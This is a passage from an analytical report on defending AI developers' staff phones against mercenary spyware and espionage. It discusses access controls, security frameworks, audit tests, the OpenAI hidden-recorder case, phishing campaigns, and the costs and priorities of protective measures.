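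These barriers control who enters a room, but they protect a conversation from spyware only if phones stay outside, because an authorized researcher may be carrying an infected phone. It isn't public whether OpenAI or Meta requires people to leave their phones outside, though OpenAI has had an obvious reason to consider it since finding a hidden recorder in a conference room.

Hiring figures suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking spying more seriously. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives counts that Reuters compiled from the data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's figure rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. OpenAI is also advertising for a senior security investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic for a threat-intelligence engineer.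 People in these jobs might well help an employee who receives a threat notification, but their job titles don't confirm it.

Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent whom Ma quotes, thinks there are too few experienced people to meet the demand. A smaller developer may therefore have to depend on an outside firm.

Google and Meta have an advantage over other developers because both already have teams that hunt for mercenary spyware. Neither company is known to have said whether an AI researcher who suspects their phone is infected can ask these teams for help.

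### Staff training

The *Wall Street Journal* described staff training at leading AI developers in October 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). The developers require staff to use privacy screens on public transit and to wipe whiteboards so that information doesn't leak through cleaners. Trainers also warn staff about romantic traps and wearing clothes with the company's name. OpenAI's briefings use old Russian attempts to recruit American diplomats as examples, including one in which women arrived at hotel rooms with champagne.

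Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice on guarding against spies in 2026, according to a *New York Times* investigation covered in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The advice includes avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. A Google AI engineer told the newspaper that a woman approached him at a New York gym and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team and later heard that she was most likely a spy.

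This advice may also help protect phones, since a new acquaintance may want only the engineer's number or a few minutes alone with the phone. Training cannot stop a zero-click attack, but staff who are used to reporting odd encounters may also be quicker to report a threat notification.

Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. This would not protect the phones of the staff who still travel, and it could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, which would cost more than lending staff phones for the trip.

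### Limits on what one account can reach

Controls inside the company's systems may do more than training to reduce the damage from an infected phone. The Korea Daily reports that Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorize access to core datasets. A spyware operator who has taken over one person's account would still need a colleague's approval. This protection is weaker if the colleague can give approval on a personal phone, since the operator may have infected that phone too.

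Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and in the documents they open. Such a system could detect a stolen account that is suddenly used to open hundreds of unfamiliar files, but it probably wouldn't detect a spyware operator who only reads the chats the employee reads every day.

OpenAI staff complained for years that too many people had access to too much information, according to a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Some employees raised concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A number of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

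One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on the chat service Slack.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository doesn't contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program "doing its job". One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

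The five sources are anonymous, and former employees can have grievances. But OpenAI didn't deny in its quoted reply that staff gave these warnings, and its transfer of so many engineers suggests it saw a real problem. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Reuters' account is relevant to phones even though the complaints concern code and documents. If an employee's Slack account can open research notes from dozens of projects, spyware on any phone signed in to that account can open them too. Narrower access limits what spyware can reach from any infected phone, including phones the company doesn't know are infected.

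### What the companies keep to themselves

Outsiders don't know how many employees of AI developers have received threat notifications, or whether their employers paid to have the phones examined. They also don't know which companies let staff read work chat or approve logins on a personal phone, or whether any of them helps relatives and former employees.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An attacker who knows that a company's executives all carry iPhones in Lockdown Mode can look for an exploit chain that works against it. Someone who knows how the IT team contacts staff can write a more convincing fake message. Apple does not disclose what triggers its notifications for a similar reason. A company's lawyers may also worry that a published promise will be used against the company after a breach.

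These reasons don't justify complete silence. An attacker would gain very little from learning that a company replaces a suspect phone on the same day, or that nobody faces discipline for reporting a notification. Job applicants and relatives would benefit from knowing both. When companies say nothing, outsiders also can't tell which ones have a careful policy and which have never thought about phones.

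Companies can share more with each other than with the public. If three developers each know of one employee who has received a spyware notification, none of them can see a pattern until they compare cases. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance.

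### What security frameworks ask for

In 2024, the research organization RAND defined five security levels for AI developers, from SL1 to SL5. Companies at higher levels can withstand more capable attackers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* judged in July 2025 that no company met SL3, the level at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. That judgment came before most of the counterintelligence hiring of 2026, so it is weak evidence of companies' current security.

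Mercenary spyware is hard to place on a scale that ranks attackers by capability. A government with few skilled hackers of its own may rank low as an attacker on a company's servers, yet it can buy an exploit chain that works on a fully updated phone. A developer that prepares only for the most capable states could overlook this threat.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists routes an attacker might use against an AI developer. An attacker could use an infected phone for several of these, including eavesdropping, reaching less secure copies of sensitive data and exploiting weaker ways to sign in.

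The most detailed successor to RAND's levels is a nonprofit task force's draft for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, a company at this level should withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The most important models must be on a network with no outside connection, which staff can use only in hardened areas called Red Zones. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned there, which rules out both personal and work phones. The walls must also block sound, so a phone left in the corridor shouldn't pick up conversations inside.

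The draft has no rule on personal phones outside Red Zones. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, whereas a company can write a phone policy in weeks. Until a later version adds a phone rule, a developer could follow the whole draft and still let its researchers discuss training methods over lunch with their phones on the table.

The draft also sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, based on access to important models and critical systems. Staff must report foreign contacts from the third level up and give notice of travel from the fourth, and the fifth adds restrictions after they leave the company. A chief executive without access to the weights might rank low, so a company still needs something like the three staff tiers to decide whose phones to protect first. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far an employer can monitor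 staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

The draft thanks OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, and states that this doesn't imply endorsement. The acknowledgement also isn't evidence that either company keeps phones out of its most sensitive rooms.

### Questions for an outside auditor

An auditor could check a developer's phone policy without making the details public. There seems to be no agreed method for this yet. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance. The study discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

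The table suggests questions to start with. The last column lists answers that an auditor shouldn't accept on their own.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| What work can staff reach from a personal phone? | An attempt to open chat, email and code on an ordinary phone with a volunteer's account; recent sign-in logs | A policy that forbids it |
| Can anyone sign in without a hardware key? | The sign-in system's settings; an attempted recovery of a test account | The number of keys handed out |
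| Whose phones get the most protection? | The company's ranking with names removed, including assistants and recent leavers | A list of executives |
| Are those phones up to date and in a hardened mode? | Inspection of a random sample, with the owners' consent | Staff's own answers |
| Which rooms are closed to phones? | Observation of several ordinary meetings | A sign on the door |
| What do travelers carry? | Loan phone records compared with travel bookings | A travel policy |
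| What happens after a threat notification? | An unannounced drill; a signed contract with an examiner; sign-in logs going back a year | A written procedure |
| Would staff report one? | An anonymous survey; the written promises staff have received | A lack of reports |

The auditor can check a random sample of phones rather than every one. Suppose the top tier has 50 people and the auditor checks 20 of their phones. If 6 of the 50 phones were out of date, the sample would miss all 6 only about 4% of the time, so finding 20 up-to-date phones makes it unlikely that as many as 6 are outdated. If only 2 were out of date, the sample would miss both about 36% of the time. Some owners will refuse, and the auditor should count the refusals rather than substitute volunteers, since people with neglected phones have more reason to refuse.

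The drill is probably the most revealing test. A volunteer calls the security team at 7 p.m. on a Friday and reports a notification from Apple, and only the head of security knows it is an exercise. The auditor records how long the team takes to end the volunteer's work sessions, reach the examiner and supply another phone. If the sessions are still open on Monday morning, the company's written procedure does not work in practice.

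## Whether protecting phones matters when attackers have other routes

A company can follow all the advice on phones and still have offices, suppliers, email accounts and employees that a spy could use instead. A skeptic could argue from this that protecting phones is mostly wasted effort:

1. An AI developer's most valuable secret is its model weights, which are not on anybody's phone.
2. A capable state can recruit an employee, phish an account, breach a supplier or plant a listening device.
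3. An attacker takes the easiest route available.
4. Making phones harder to infect therefore sends the attacker elsewhere and barely changes the company's risk.

There is good evidence that spies use routes other than phones. This would make protecting phones pointless only if attackers who fail on a phone could easily switch to another route, and only some can.

### What spies have tried to get

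Most known spying on AI companies has been after something other than model weights, which aren't on phones. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI infrastructure, according to IANS. Whoever hid a recorder in an OpenAI conference room in September 2026 could only have wanted to know what people said there. Spyware on the right person's phone could have picked up those conversations, and perhaps some of the documents Ding took.

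A company might not notice or disclose a theft of weights, so the lack of public cases doesn't prove that nobody has tried. An attacker who wants only the weights would use a phone mainly to find out who has access to them and to misuse those people's sign-ins.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a meeting room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with the government in that room. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings there.

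*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the allegations. Before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders sat. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a continuous recorder and listen to it live. OpenAI's security staff later found a second, similar recorder in his bag.

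Alfozan is charged with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer has made this central to the defense. In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defense argues that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" for either theory. Prosecutors replied that their investigation isn't over. They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

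Prosecutors say the Saudi government booked one-way flights home for Alfozan and his family, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. This suggests the government was willing to help him, but not that it sent him. On November 24, the judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Prosecutors have since asked for him to be returned to custody (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

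Whether or not a government was involved, somebody got a recorder into an executive meeting room at OpenAI, and no phone setting would have prevented that. But the recorder covered only one room, and OpenAI found it about two days after it was placed. An infected phone could have recorded the same meetings, and later ones elsewhere, for an operator the FBI couldn't arrest. The spyware in Operation Triangulation went unnoticed on phones at Kaspersky for about four years. This comparison overstates the advantage of phones, though, because nobody knows how many hidden recorders are still in place.

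### Phishing, suppliers and recruitment

Phishing costs far less than mercenary spyware. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes phishing campaigns in July 2026 by a China-aligned group that the security company calls TA419. The hackers wanted Microsoft 365 logins, according to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026).

Suspected Chinese hackers sent emails in the names of real people, including Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official. The emails invited experts to join an AI policy panel that didn't exist or to help with a Senate report. In February, the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for feedback on military uses of Claude, the company's AI model. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group targeted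 fewer than ten people. Proofpoint, a security company, took this as a sign that the hackers were interested in how the United States makes AI policy rather than in stealing technology. The case is good evidence that spies use phishing around AI companies, but weak evidence that phishing can get them a developer's research. China has repeatedly denied US accusations of hacking.

Hackers have also tried to phish AI developers' staff. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that a Chinese-speaking group had emailed malware to fewer than ten people connected to one leading US AI organization. Later that year, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent OpenAI staff malicious attachments. OpenAI said its security controls had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes (Fiegerman,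 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). This may be the same campaign that Axios reported.

The success of OpenAI's email filters is a problem for the skeptic's argument. The filters don't cover a WhatsApp message to an employee's personal phone, so an attacker whose emails are blocked has a reason to try the phone next. If attackers always take the easiest route, every improvement to a company's other defenses makes unprotected phones a more attractive target.

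Attackers can also steal from an AI developer's suppliers, which phone security for the developer's staff can't prevent. In 2026, hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the stolen material may include some of the data that Mercor sells, and it could help somebody impersonate the experts Mercor hires. One person familiar with the matter said that Mercor had paid a ransom, but the hackers may release or sell the data anyway. The auction suggests that the thieves wanted money, but a state could have bought the data and would then have learned things about how AI developers train their models that it probably couldn't have found on one researcher's phone.

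The broadest evidence on recruitment comes from the *New York Times* investigation of December 2026, which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. As IANS summarizes it, AI companies face spies from China, Russia and Persian Gulf states, and from corporate competitors. One member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy feigns romantic interest, had nearly doubled in a year, though some of the increase may come from staff reporting more of what they see. A US defense agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from defense contractors and universities in its latest annual report, up from just over 2,700 in the previous one. That increase is much smaller, but the figures aren't specific to AI.

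### Whether attackers can simply switch

A state won't necessarily attack by the easiest route, because its teams have different skills and orders. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a China-linked group that probably only breaks into email accounts, perhaps because that is what its contract covers. If its emails fail, the group is more likely to write better emails than to buy an exploit chain or get somebody a job at OpenAI. Another team might do those things, but it might have been trying already.

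Attackers also differ in how easily they can switch to other routes, and protecting phones does the most good against those that would find it hard. A government that buys mercenary spyware often does so because it can't build its own, and it may have nobody who could get hired at an AI developer. It has already paid the vendor's entry fee, so attacking another phone costs it little. But if a researcher's phone is up to date and in Lockdown Mode, the government has to wait for its vendor to find a way in or fall back on phishing, which hardware security keys make much harder.

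The most capable states, by contrast, can write their own exploits, tamper with suppliers, break into phone companies as Salt Typhoon did, and wait years for a recruit to be promoted. If one of them badly wants a particular secret, a hardened phone will probably delay it rather than stop it. The skeptic is close to right about these states, although even they have a limited number of good agents and exploits, and lose some when an operation fails.

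Some governments fall between the two. Saudi Arabia reportedly bought Pegasus, and it also has citizens working in Silicon Valley whom it could pressure. But a corporate competitor would struggle to buy mercenary spyware and is more likely to hire away or bribe an employee, so phone security offers little protection against competitors.

Forcing attackers to use people instead of phones makes spying riskier for the spy. Somebody who plants a recorder or copies documents in California can go to prison there, while a spyware operator can work from another country. Colleagues also have a chance to notice something odd. The threat of prison could become a weaker deterrent if the US government prosecutes fewer cases. According to the *Times*, the Trump administration disbanded a strike force that had charged 25 cases of technology theft by the end of 2024, although the Justice Department announced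 a new task force on AI in November 2026.

### How a phone helps with the other routes

An attacker can also use one route to open another, which the skeptic overlooks by treating them as alternatives. Besides exposing spoken research plans and open sign-in sessions, an infected phone can help a recruiter decide whom to approach and how. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, says an approach rarely starts with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. A recruiter can learn from a researcher's messages which conferences the researcher attends, whether they are unhappy at work and whether they have debts or an affair to hide.

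Phishing also works better with material stolen from a phone. TA419 had to invent a panel and pose as people its targets may never have met. With access to a colleague's phone, it could have continued a real conversation from that colleague's account.

Protecting phones is also worthwhile because it protects employees and their families. Spyware exposes an employee's medical worries, family arguments and children's whereabouts, and it can endanger relatives who live under the government that bought it. If the attacker gets the company's research from a supplier instead, protecting the phone has still helped the employee, though not the company. An employer whose work makes people targets has some responsibility for that harm, even if it never affects the business.

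### An example with numbers

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing important secrets through a phone, and a 30% chance of losing them through all other routes combined. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (0.95 × 0.70), or 33.5%. Halving the phone risk to 2.5% reduces that chance to 1 − (0.975 × 0.70), or about 31.8%. The skeptic can fairly call that a small improvement.

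If the company first improves its other defenses, so that the other routes carry only a 5% risk, the total risk is about 9.8%. Halving the phone risk then cuts the total to 7.4%, a reduction of about a quarter.

The second result looks far better mostly because it is divided by a smaller total. Halving the phone risk removes about 1.8 percentage points of risk in the first case and 2.4 in the second. If the risks are independent, the benefit is the reduction in phone risk multiplied by the chance that nothing else goes wrong, or 0.025 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the risk from other routes. A company with weak defenses elsewhere therefore gets nearly as much from protecting its phones as a company with strong ones, though it also has bigger problems to fix.

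The risks probably aren't independent, and the result depends on how they are connected. Each of the last three rows of the table starts from the 5% and 30% risks and changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Total before | Total after halving phone risk | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, other routes 30% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 1.8 |
| Independent, other routes 5% | 9.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
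| 60% of the losses prevented on phones happen through another route instead | 33.5% | 32.8% | 0.7 |
| Phone losses happen only in years when another route also succeeds | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Material from phones helps later attacks, so other routes also fall, from 30% to 29% | 33.5% | 30.8% | 2.7 |

The 60% row represents the skeptic's argument that attackers who fail on a phone often get in some other way. Protecting phones has no effect on the total only if all of them do, which would make the figure 100%. The figure may be close to 100% for the most capable states, but that is very unlikely for a government that depends on a spyware vendor.

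In the row with no reduction, a determined attacker tries every route at once and succeeds by several. The company suffers a loss that year whatever it does about phones, but it may lose less if the attacker doesn't also have a recording of every meeting. The calculation leaves this out because it counts only whether there was a loss. It also counts a month of a researcher's chats the same as a stolen model, which probably overstates the importance of phones. A company that can estimate the damage from each kind of loss should multiply each risk by its estimate before comparing them.

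### What to pay for first

Phone protection costs too little to take much money from a company's other defenses, which weakens the skeptic's case. For the company with 1,000 employees in the earlier example, second phones and security keys cost about $344,000 in the first year. Most counterintelligence staff at AI companies earn between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, according to Ma, so the phone budget would pay for about one of them. If Anthropic's 33 counterintelligence hires of 2026 are all paid in that range, they cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year. Anthropic is larger than the company in the example, but phones and keys for a company five times that size would still cost only about $1.7 million in the first year.

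Staff's patience is harder to obtain. People who have to carry a second phone, unlock it with a long passcode and leave it outside meetings may be less willing to accept the next security rule, even if it is more important. The order below therefore starts with measures that cost little and cause little annoyance, or that protect against several routes of attack.

| Order | Measure | Cost for 1,000 employees | Routes it makes harder |
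|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt updates and hardened modes for the top and middle tiers | About 150 hours of staff time, at half an hour each | Phones |
| 2 | Hardware keys for everyone, with phone-based sign-in and recovery turned off | $100,000 once | Phishing, phones |
| 3 | Narrower access to research, and a second person's approval for the most sensitive systems | Mostly engineers' time | Insiders, phishing, phones |
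| 4 | Second phones for the top tier, and a contract with a forensic examiner | $41,000 a year, plus the examiner's fees | Phones |
| 5 | Counterintelligence staff, checks on suppliers and searches for hidden devices | $200,000 to $500,000 a year for each investigator | Insiders, suppliers, planted devices |
| 6 | Second phones for those in the middle tier who need them | Up to $203,000 a year | Phones |

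Hardware keys come before second phones because they would also have stopped most attempts to steal passwords the way TA419 did. Narrower access may be the most valuable item in the table, since it limits what attackers get whether they recruited an employee, stole a login or infected a phone. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar lesson from the recorder at OpenAI. Narrower access comes third only because it takes months, while the company can finish the first two in a few weeks.

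The skeptic's argument is most useful for judging the measures near the bottom of the table. A company that still lets hundreds of people open research they don't need should fix that before it buys 250 second phones, replaces phones that still get updates, or scans every employee's phone each month. A company worried mainly about a capable state should also put investigators and supplier checks ahead of second phones, because that attacker has the most other ways in.

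A startup with 20 employees can't afford an investigator, but it can give everyone two security keys for about $2,000 and spend an afternoon updating phones and turning on their hardened modes.
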